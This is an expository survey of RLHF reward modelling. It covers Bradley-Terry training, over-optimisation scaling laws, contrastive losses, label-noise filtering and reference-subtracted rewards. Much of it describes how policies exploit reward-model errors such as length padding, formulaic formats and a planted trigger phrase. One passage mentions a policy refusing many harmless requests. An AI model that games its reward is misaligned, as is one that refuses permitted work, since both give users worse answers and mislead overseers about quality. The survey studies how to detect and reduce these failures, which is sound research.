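# Contrastive and reference-based rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

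## How a reward is learned from comparisons and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which response to a prompt is better. It is useful for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict these judgements by giving each response a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one component of post-training, alongside the imitation of example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

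A reward model is an estimate from limited, noisy data, and training a language model hard against it tends to produce responses whose scores overstate their quality. One family of remedies bases the reward on how a response compares with another response to the same prompt, rather than on its score alone. Whether this helps depends on what the reward model learns from comparisons and which of its errors harm training.

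### The pipeline

The usual recipe comes from InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of a text, and hired about 40 contractors to supply human judgement. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those responses, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is called the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

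Contractors then ranked four to nine model responses for each prompt in a second dataset of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model started as a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. The team trained it to score the winner of each pair above the loser.

In the last step, the SFT model became the policy, the term for the language model during reinforcement learning. The policy wrote responses to prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. No human judged these responses. Contractors later preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

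People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one of their examples, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The human rater prefers the longer answer. The data record that preference but not the reason for it, which could be the name, the caution or the length.

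### What the comparisons determine

To turn such records into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it a 95% chance.

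Training looks for the scores under which the recorded judgements are most probable. With y_w for the winner of a pair and y_l for the loser, that means minimising

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss is 0.05 when the scores favor the labelled winner by 3 points, 0.69 when they tie, and 3.05 when they favor the loser by 3 points. Each training step widens the winner's lead over the loser in proportion to 1 − σ(lead). This factor is close to zero when the scores clearly agree with the label and close to one when they clearly contradict it, so a mislabelled pair has a large effect on training.

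Now add to every score some quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). The difference inside the loss becomes

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

The added term cancels because the loss depends only on this difference between scores. r and r′ therefore fit any set of comparisons equally well, even if c(x) is +10 for a question about cooking and −4 for a question about tax. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two such reward functions equivalent in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Comparisons determine how the rewards of responses to the same prompt differ, but not the overall level of reward for each prompt.

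Developers often set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the contractors' own responses scored 0 on average. This shifts every score by the same constant, so it doesn't fix the level of scores on each individual prompt. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores on every prompt towards a common centre.

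### Training the policy

The score that comes straight out of the reward model is the raw reward. Reinforcement learning rarely maximises it alone. The standard objective is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a fixed reference policy, usually the SFT model. The coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The reward model was trained on responses much like those of the SFT model, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from that model.

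The reference policy is a model, and the objective uses the probabilities it assigns to text. A reference response is a single text that the policy's response to the same prompt is compared with, and the objective can use that text's score. The two are easy to confuse because the SFT model can both serve as the reference policy and generate the reference response.

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO makes a response more likely if its reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. The expected reward comes from another network, the critic, which learns to predict reward during training. PPO also clips its objective, so that once an output's probability has moved about 20% in the favoured direction from its value under the previous policy, moving it further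 brings no gain.

A critic is typically about as large as the policy and has to learn from a single score at the end of each response. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a critic. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the paper's experiments), and GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

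Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model as well. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, in which the best policy's probability for a response is proportional to

(probability under the reference policy) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Solving this equation for r gives the reward as β times the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term would take a great deal of computation, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO therefore inserts the log-ratio into the loss above and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

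### Three kinds of error

Label noise, meaning comparisons recorded the wrong way round or made on near-ties, is common. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Random noise mostly shrinks the gaps between scores. If labellers record one comparison in ten backwards, a response that everybody finds better wins nine times in ten, and the loss is lowest when its score leads by log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2 points, however large the true difference in quality. The responses are still ranked correctly if there are enough comparisons, but when there are few, individual mistakes can reverse the order.

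A prompt-level offset, the c(x) that does not affect the loss, shifts the scores of all responses to one prompt equally, so it does not affect a choice among those responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true reward plus a constant. This score is numerically wrong but ranks every response correctly, so selecting the top scorer from more samples cannot make results systematically worse. Offsets cause problems when scores from different prompts or different reward models are compared or combined. A dull answer to a prompt with a high offset can outscore an excellent answer to another prompt, and PPO's critic has to learn each prompt's score level before it can tell the two apart. Eisenstein and colleagues needed their extra penalty because they combined several reward models, and a median or minimum over networks with different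 offsets is meaningless.

A systematic error, such as a bonus for length, depends on the response itself. The South African example shows how one can arise. If the better answer in the training data is usually longer, a reward model can fit the comparisons well by scoring length. Held-out comparisons from the same source don't expose the fault. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in their random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on such comparisons, yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, on both summaries and assistant dialogue. Averaging several reward models removed some of these idiosyncratic errors but not the errors that the models shared. Policies trained against the combined score still wrote overlong summaries, and assistants still used formulaic answer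 formats.

### Over-optimisation

Reward hacking occurs when the policy exploits errors in the reward model to score well without giving better responses. The observable result is over-optimisation, in which further training raises the raw reward while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and collecting that many human labels is expensive.

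*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. The researchers treated this "gold" model's scores as the true measure of quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They set aside a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each smaller model and tracked both its score and the gold model's. They did this with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest.

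The raw reward went on rising. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then declined. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

- d · (a − b · log d) under PPO,
- d · (a − b · d) under best-of-n,

with constants a and b fitted to each case. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) for PPO and at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n, so a smaller b postpones the downturn. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also raised the gold score, although below about 2,000 of them the reward models barely beat chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one of 1.2 billion.

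In this setting, the KL penalty had about the same effect as early stopping. It stopped the policy sooner on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

The comparisons contained no label noise, because the gold model always marked the response it scored higher as the winner, yet over-optimisation still appeared. Gao and colleagues also show that if the raw reward were a normally distributed true reward plus independent normal noise, selecting for it would raise true quality by less than the scores suggest but would never lower it. They explain the decline by arguing that optimisation leads the policy to responses unlike those in the training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds, so the error is systematic rather than random. Because a gold model supplied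 the labels, the experiment leaves out a further source of error, which is that human labels can differ from what people want.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also describes DPO and similar methods when win rates replace gold scores. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, here GPT-4, prefers the policy's response to a comparison response.

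Adding comparisons raises the attainable gain slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the Gao design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons. The true gain at the best amount of optimisation grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the theory behind that law, squaring the number of comparisons multiplies the attainable gain by roughly 1.4. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They selected and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, so the law's extension to PPO is still a conjecture. Another option is to collect new data from the policy's latest responses, but Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, still found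 some over-optimisation after four rounds of retraining, with diminishing gains after the third.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three responses. The reference response has a raw reward of 2.0. Response A is good and scores 3.0. Response B is padded with repetition and worse than A, but it scores 6.0.

A prompt-level offset of 10 points would raise the scores on this prompt to 12, 13 and 16 and leave every gap the same. B's 3-point lead over A is a systematic error, because it comes from the padding. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead corresponds to a predicted 95% chance that people would choose B over A.

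Reinforcement learning on this reward raises the odds of B against A. With β = 1, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies those odds by e³, about 20, compared with the reference policy. Raising β to 3 reduces the factor to 2.7, but no value of β shifts the odds towards A. GRPO would also make A less likely if the policy wrote all three responses as one group, because their mean reward would be 3.67 and A's reward is below that.

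A comparison with another response can enter this process at three points. During the reward model's training, the Bradley-Terry loss already contrasts a winner with a loser, and contrastive losses add further contrasts. After scoring, the developer can subtract the reference response's score of 2.0 from the other scores to get a centred reward, or pass the difference through a function that caps it. The developer can also give the reward model the reference response and the policy's response together, so that it evaluates them as a pair.

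## Training the reward model with contrastive losses

The Bradley-Terry loss already contrasts a preferred response with a rejected one, so it is not obvious what a further "contrastive" loss could add. In machine learning the term usually means a loss that trains a network to pick a matching item out of a set of non-matching ones. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, start from an objective of this family, in which each candidate has a score T. With one preferred and one rejected response, it reduces to

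log [ e^(T_w) / (e^(T_w) + e^(T_l)) ] = log σ(T_w − T_l).

This is the Bradley-Terry objective with T as the reward. Ordinary reward-model training is therefore contrastive learning with a single negative example. The losses researchers add to it act on the network's internal representations of the responses as well as the final scores.

### What the added loss acts on

A reward model maps a prompt and response to a vector h, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the vector's entries, r = w · h. The preferred response outscores the rejected one by w · (h_w − h_l), and the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference. The loss can be low even when the two vectors are almost the same. For example, two vectors of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are only about 1.4 apart, but if w has length 2.1 and points from h_l to h_w, the scores differ by about 3. A shift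 of 0.7 in one of the vectors, 7% of its length, could then halve that difference.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) saw signs of this in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, an early attempt to bring contrastive learning into reward modelling. The vectors that an ordinary reward model produced for chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily. The team added a second term to the training loss:

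total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · contrastive loss,

where λ sets the weight of the new term. One version comes from SimCSE, a method for learning sentence representations. Each response passes through the network twice, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. This gives two slightly different vectors, h_i and h_i′, which form a positive pair. The vectors of the other responses in the training batch serve as negatives. With s for cosine similarity and τ for a constant that controls how much the closest negatives count, the added loss is

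contrastive loss = − average over i of log [ e^(s(h_i, h_i′)/τ) / Σ_j e^(s(h_i, h_j′)/τ) ].

Minimising the contrastive loss pulls the two versions of a response together and pushes them away from every other response in the batch, including the other response in its preference pair. A variant applies the same formula to the difference vectors h_w − h_l, so the positive pair is two versions of the same comparison and the negatives are other comparisons.

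The version that works on single responses uses no preference labels, so reversed labels can't corrupt it. But information about which response is better still comes entirely from the Bradley-Terry term. In the variant with difference vectors, the two terms partly oppose each other because the Bradley-Terry term gives all the differences a shared component along w, while the contrastive term pushes them apart. Vectors with thousands of entries can accommodate both. The network may then keep more of what distinguishes one comparison from another, instead of reducing them all to a single cue such as length, but the formula doesn't ensure that the extra detail is what people care about.

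Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) combine the supervised ranking loss with an unsupervised contrastive loss in *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning*. They report that the reward model generalised better, reinforcement learning was more stable, and the final policy matched human preferences better. These results are evidence of a better reward model and a better policy. However, the stability isn't evidence of less over-optimisation, because training can be stable even when the policy is optimising an inaccurate reward. Showing less over-optimisation would require an independent measure of quality during training, such as the gold model of Gao and colleagues.

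Preference labels can also determine which vectors a contrastive loss pulls together. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) compares the network's state partway through a response with its later states. The loss raises the similarity of future states along preferred responses and lowers it along randomly sampled rejected ones. The resulting representations can also steer generation towards a desired end state. Nath and colleagues found that steering a Llama 3 model towards helpfulness this way raised helpfulness by 9.6% over a supervised fine-tuning baseline. This result is for controlled generation and doesn't show how a policy would perform under long optimisation against the reward.

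### Finding the wrong labels

Increasing the contrast between preferred and rejected responses is useful only if the preference labels are correct. *Secrets of RLHF Part II* estimates the quality of each label by training ten reward models on the same comparisons and averaging how much higher they score the labelled winner than the loser. A clearly negative average suggests a wrong label, and an average near zero suggests an ambiguous one.

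To test each group's contribution, the team sorted the comparisons by average lead, split them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. On validation data, models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The rest of the data helped, although the tenth with the strongest preferences wasn't the best training set on its own. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites this work for an estimate that about 20–30% of that dataset's preferences are noisy.

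*Secrets of RLHF Part II* has three treatments for such data. One is to reverse the labels that the vote marks as wrong. Another is to soften the labels. If d is the lead of the labelled winner and ε the assumed chance of a mistake, the loss becomes

− (1 − ε) · log σ(d) − ε · log σ(−d).

This loss is lowest at d = log((1 − ε)/ε), so training no longer increases d without limit. The last treatment replaces d in the ordinary loss with d − m, where the margin m grows with the strength of the estimated preference. Training therefore pushes for a larger d when the preference is clear than when it is marginal.

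Each treatment uses reward models to evaluate the data that trained them. A model that selects its own training data tends to keep examples that agree with its mistakes, and further training reinforces those mistakes. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this with two reward models. In each batch, each model selects the comparisons on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. Both models also go through the data from large to small reward margins, which keeps them at a similar level.

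They tested the method by randomly reversing 20% or 40% of the training labels. The table gives the RewardBench accuracy of 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on HH-RLHF. RewardBench is a separate benchmark of response pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Training method | No added noise | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
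| Easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| One model filters its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Two models filter each other's data | 77.6% | 76.2–77.2% | 74.4% |

Much of the gain over ordinary training comes from the order of the data. Self-filtering did worse than the same easy-to-hard order without a filter, which supports the worry about self-reinforcing mistakes. Averaging two independently trained reward models reached only 68.8%, so a second network isn't enough by itself. The advantage was also much smaller on test pairs from the same source as the training data. With 40% of HH-RLHF labels reversed, the scores were 61.1% and 60.0%.

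The method also improved policies. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to DPO, with two policies that filter each other's comparisons, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with the target responses from supervised fine-tuning. With ties counted as half a win, the method's win rate averaged 76.3% across three tasks and three noise levels, against 71.6% for the best alternative. They also trained PPO policies on the filtered reward models and found better dialogue and summaries. None of these tests shows whether the true quality of responses would decline with longer training.

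Random reversals are also the easiest test for such a filter, because they have no pattern and a model that has learned anything useful tends to assign them a high loss. Even the ordinary reward model detected them well. Of the 40% of comparisons with the highest loss under that model, 78% were ones the team had reversed, compared with 83% for the jointly trained model and 40% for random selection.

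### Pairs that break a misleading cue

A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong features, such as length, even when the labels are correct. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to how developers build comparisons. Both responses in a pair usually address the prompt, so a reward model can often predict the winner without using the prompt. If a feature such as length or bold type correlates perfectly with quality, no amount of such data can separate the two.

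Their solution is to borrow responses from other prompts. For each comparison they take both responses from two other examples and add 14 new pairs:

- In eight pairs, one of the two original responses meets a borrowed one, and the original wins because it is on topic.
- In six pairs, two borrowed responses meet, and the label is a tie.

If a misleading cue identifies the winner in every original pair regardless of the prompt, it does no better than chance in the eight new pairs that have a winner, because borrowed responses carry the cue as often as original ones. Its accuracy therefore falls from 100% on the original pairs to about 56% (five in nine) across all nine untied pairs.

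Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach the network much. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded their training set from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from safety and from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that maths and code suffer less from misleading cues.

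The policy results are stronger than the accuracy results. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, a DPO policy trained on the new model's judgements won 52.5% of comparisons against GPT-4 after a statistical correction for length, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Without the correction, the win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, so most of the improvement comes from giving similarly appealing answers in far fewer words. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3% with the correction and slightly beat the new model on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. A large part of the benefit on these benchmarks therefore seems to come from controlling length.

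Two further tests bear on reward hacking. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning responses in the training data, then inserted it into new responses at random. The ordinary reward model favoured responses with the phrase, while the model trained on borrowed pairs favoured them much less. They also compared the best of 8 sampled responses with the best of 64. The larger sample raised the length-corrected win rate from 36.9% to 40.5% under the ordinary model, and from 47.7% to 62.8% under the one trained on borrowed pairs. A reward with fewer exploitable errors should produce this larger gain. The win rate rose under both models, however, so the test doesn't show where over-optimisation would begin.

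*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the borrowed pairs effective. It adds adversarial samples to the training data and reports that the resulting reward models are harder to hack and lead to better results in RLHF.

### Feedback from the policy's own responses

A fixed set of comparisons covers only the policy's earlier responses. Collecting new human labels as the policy changes is expensive, and Wolf and colleagues found diminishing gains even when they retrained with new labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use the policy's latest responses without new labels.

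They give the reward model a second output, V(x), which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score above this value count as good and those below it as bad, and the method drops responses that are too close to call. The threshold loosens as training proceeds. With one good and one bad response, the loss is

− log σ(r_good − V(x)) − log σ(V(x) − r_bad).

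This loss is the sum of two Bradley-Terry terms, each comparing a response with the predicted average, V(x), because there is no second response to compare it with. The update raises the score of the good response, lowers that of the bad one and holds V(x) fixed. The policy then trains on the updated reward, and its new responses become the data for the next round.

Average reward-model accuracy over six benchmarks rose only slightly, from 76.0% to 77.3%, while more training on existing comparisons gave 76.4%. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one left the average almost unchanged at 76.1%. Replacing V(x) with the actual mean score of the group cut it to 68.6%. That drop is surprisingly large, since the method trains V(x) to predict that mean, and it suggests that the procedure is sensitive to small changes.

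Wang and colleagues also trained a new 4-billion-parameter policy on the improved reward model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.2%, compared with 51.7% for the original reward model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, training on the original reward had lowered the policy's win rate from 31.9% to 30.2%, whereas training on the improved reward raised it to 33.9%. This may mean that the policy over-optimised less, but the differences are only a few percentage points and depend on one automated judge.

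The theoretical argument for the method is that reinforcement learning leads the policy towards responses on which the reward model is wrong, and that these responses are therefore informative. But the labels come from the reward model. In the earlier worked example, the good response A scores below the average of the three responses and the padded response B scores above it. If V(x) is close to that average, the method labels B good and A bad, and the update increases the error. The method can sharpen a ranking that is mostly right, but it provides no direct way to detect that a confident ranking is wrong.

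### Reconstructing the reward after training

The same mathematics can help to diagnose a policy that developers have already trained. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, contrast responses from the policy after RLHF with responses from the model it started as. A new network scores one response from the trained policy and several from the starting model, four by default, and learns to pick out the first:

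probability of picking response i = e^(R(x, y_i)) / Σ_j e^(R(x, y_j)).

This works because of the result behind DPO, which relates the reward to the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. The prompt-only term cancels here too. The method needs samples from both models but no access to the original reward model. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores ranked responses much as the originals did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. Retraining the same starting model on the reconstructed reward produced a policy that a GPT-4 judge could barely tell from the original.

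Beigi and colleagues then split the reconstructed reward into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They apply it to the vector that the final linear layer turns into a score, so the score splits into one contribution per feature. They compare each feature's contribution on a small set of known hacked responses with its usual level, and flag features that add reward and lie more than two standard deviations above that level. In a policy with a length bias, they found 22 such features. Eight reflected wordy elaboration, six restatement, five needless caveats, and three list-like padding.

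The flagged part of the reward also identifies hacked responses. Given one hacked and one ordinary response, it ranked the hacked one as more suspicious 86–91% of the time, depending on the type of hacking, compared with 68–72% for the raw reward.

In a synthetic setting with a known true reward, subtracting a multiple of the flagged part and retraining the policy reduced over-optimisation. Ordinary PPO reached a true reward of 3.52, which the proxy reward overstated by 1.86. With the correction, the true reward was 4.38 and the overstatement 0.41. With a stronger KL penalty instead, they were 3.78 and 1.42. In another test, the corrected policy refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and refused harmful ones slightly more often than before.

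*HARVE* (2026) edits the reward model, without retraining it, before any policy exploits it. It uses a small set of matched pairs, each with a good response and a hacked one, to find directions in the representation associated with hacking. It then removes the component of the weight vector w along those directions, so that movement along them no longer changes the score. Across eight reward models, this improved resistance to hacked responses and preserved general performance, but the results cover only the accuracy of the reward models, not the policies trained with them.

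### When most annotators share a bias

Suppose annotators make 100 similar comparisons between a concise, better answer and a longer, worse one, and choose the longer answer in 70 of them. A reward model that fits these labels scores the longer answer higher by log(70/30), or about 0.85 points. Its loss is 0.36 on each of the 70 wrong labels and 1.20 on each of the 30 right ones.

Suppose 70 of 100 comparisons wrongly prefer the longer answer and 30 correctly prefer the shorter one. A reward model trained on them learns to favor the longer answer, so a filter that drops the 30% of comparisons with the highest loss removes every correct label. The remaining 70 all prefer the longer answer, so further training increases its lead in reward without limit. A second reward model trained on the same data would also favor the longer answer, so checking the filter with it would lead to the same deletions.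 A vote of ten such models would treat the 30 correct labels as mistakes and reverse them. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same limit when they averaged reward models, because averaging didn't remove the errors the models shared. Softer labels would restrain the longer answer's lead but wouldn't reverse it.

The counts would be the same if the longer answer were better and 30 annotators had made mistakes. The filter's deletion of the minority labels would then be correct. No method that relies only on agreement among the labels can distinguish the two cases. A contrastive loss on the representations doesn't change the majority label, and if it makes long and short answers easier to tell apart, it may give the final layer a clearer length signal.

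Borrowed responses add some outside information: an answer should fit its prompt. They weaken a length bonus that applies to every answer. But a reward model could satisfy all the new pairs by ranking on-topic answers above off-topic ones and still preferring the longer of two on-topic answers. The original biased comparisons stay in the training set and support that rule. The policies trained by Liu and colleagues did write much shorter answers, which suggests that their reward models didn't learn the rule in full.

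Correcting a shared bias takes judgements from people or systems that don't have it. Zhang and colleagues propose that experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate the noise rate. This sample could also reveal whether the errors lean one way, provided the new judges don't share the bias. Beigi and colleagues need about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking for their diagnosis, and somebody has to recognise the behaviour as hacking before it can be labelled.

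## Subtracting the reward of a reference response

Contrastive losses change the reward model itself, but developers can also leave it unchanged and adjust the reward used in reinforcement learning. The simplest adjustment is to subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a training procedure around this subtraction and called the result the contrastive reward.

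The idea has precedents. *Leftover Lunch* (2023) trains a language model on a fixed set of responses and subtracts a learned estimate of the reference policy's score on the prompt. Shen and colleagues use the scores of sampled responses instead of a learned estimate.

### The procedure

Before reinforcement learning begins, the SFT model writes k responses to every training prompt (k = 5 in the main experiments). The reward model scores them, and the developer stores the mean score for each prompt. During PPO, the policy writes a new response, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts the stored mean. With y₁, …, y_k for the reference responses,

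centred reward = r(x, y) − (1/k) · [r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, y_k)].

The code multiplies this by a scaling factor λ, and PPO trains the policy on the result with the usual KL penalty. The reference responses never change, so the extra computation is one round of sampling and scoring before training.

In the earlier worked example, subtracting the reference response's score of 2.0 leaves the good response A with a centred reward of 1.0 and the padded response B with 4.0. A prompt-level offset would raise the stored mean and both responses' scores equally, so the centred rewards would not change. B still leads A by 3 points because the same number is subtracted from both scores.

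The subtraction does change comparisons between prompts. Suppose the SFT model's responses to another prompt average 9.0 and the policy's response scores 9.5. That response's raw reward is far above A's 3.0, but its centred reward is 0.5, half of A's.

### The rescaling factor

The PPO implementation that Shen and colleagues started from divides each reward by the running standard deviation of the rewards. They noticed that this standard deviation kept growing during training, so the rewards shrank and the policy learned poorly. Training went better without the division. Subtraction also makes rewards smaller, however, and they compare its effect to lowering the learning rate. To restore the original scale, they multiply the centred reward by

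λ = running mean of the raw reward / running mean of the centred reward.

Their prose describes the ratio the other way round, but only this version restores the scale.

The denominator causes problems at the start of training. The policy begins as a copy of the SFT model, so its responses score about as well as the reference responses and the centred reward averages about zero. Suppose the SFT model's responses have an average raw reward of 2.0 over all prompts and the policy's responses average g points higher. Then λ = (2 + g)/g. A gain of 2 points gives λ = 2, and a gain of 0.1 gives λ = 21. If the policy happens to score slightly below the SFT model, at g = −0.1, λ is −19 and the negative sign reverses every reward, so PPO would favour the responses that score worse. Shen and colleagues do not say how they handled this. Setting a minimum value for the denominator, or delaying the rescaling,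 would avoid the worst cases.

λ also depends on the reward model's zero point, which the comparisons do not determine. If the SFT model's responses averaged 0 instead of 2.0, λ would be 1 throughout training. If they averaged −2.0, λ would stay negative until the policy had gained 2 points. The formula therefore needs a reward model whose scores start out positive on average. And because λ multiplies the reward but not the KL penalty, it shifts the balance between the two.

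### The claimed benefits

Shen and colleagues claim five benefits for the centred reward:

- Penalising uncertainty: prompts on which the reward model is often wrong have less influence on training.
- Robustness: if the reward model makes mistakes at the same rate on all prompts, the mistakes scale every reward by the same factor and do not change which policy is best.
- Improvement over the baseline: the reward encourages responses that differ substantially from what the SFT model already writes.
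- Calibration to difficulty: prompts to which good answers are rare count for less.
- Lower variance: the rewards fluctuate less, which makes PPO's updates steadier.

They argue for these benefits using a theorem about a simplified reward of either 0 or 1, and they assume that the two responses' scores are independent.

The claim about variance also has a simpler justification. Let S be the standard deviation of the average score from one prompt to another, and s the standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. At the start of training, the raw reward has a variance of S² + s². Subtracting the stored mean of k reference responses removes S² but adds the mean's sampling variance, s²/k, so the centred reward has a variance of s² + s²/k. The variance therefore falls whenever S² is larger than s²/k, which means S has to exceed about 0.45 · s with five reference responses and s with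 one.

### Comparisons with ordinary PPO

In the main experiments, the SFT models, reward models and policies were all based on Meta's Llama 7B language model. The training data were OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit post summaries, a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU), and HH-RLHF. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning alone, DPO and ordinary PPO.

GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the team counted contradictory verdicts as ties. In a "human-assisted" version, three annotators judged all the ties by majority vote, and GPT-4's other verdicts stood. The team used 100 prompts each for harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses against ordinary PPO.

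| Prompts | Human-assisted (win / tie / loss) | GPT-4 alone (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0 or 48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5 | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8 |
| Reddit summaries | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 39.0 / 49.0 / 12.0 |
| PKU safety | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 | 24.7 / 58.3 / 17.6 |

The helpfulness row has two human-assisted results because the main table gives 58.0% wins and the table on the number of reference responses gives 48.0% for what should be the same comparison. The lower figure is probably right, because the main table's three percentages for this comparison are identical to those for summaries against DPO, which suggests a copying error. The summary percentages also add up to 103. These discrepancies remain in the latest version, which Shen and colleagues posted two days after the first.

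If we use the lower figure for helpfulness, the human-assisted lead over PPO is 18 to 28 percentage points on the first three sets. With 100 prompts, the standard error of such a lead is about 7 to 9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 6-point lead on PKU is much weaker evidence, since it could easily arise by chance even with 300 prompts.

The team also judged responses with two public reward models: UltraRM, which scores one response at a time, and PairRM, which compares two. They used 500 prompts each for HH-RLHF and PKU and 200 for summaries. On HH-RLHF and PKU, the policy trained with the centred reward beat ordinary PPO much more often under PairRM (77.2% and 76.3% of prompts) than under UltraRM (54.4% and 51.8%, which is close to even). On summaries, it won 75.5% under PairRM, while its win rate under UltraRM is 74.0% in one table and 80.0% in another. The 74.0%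 matches the result for a single reference response, so it too may be a copying error.

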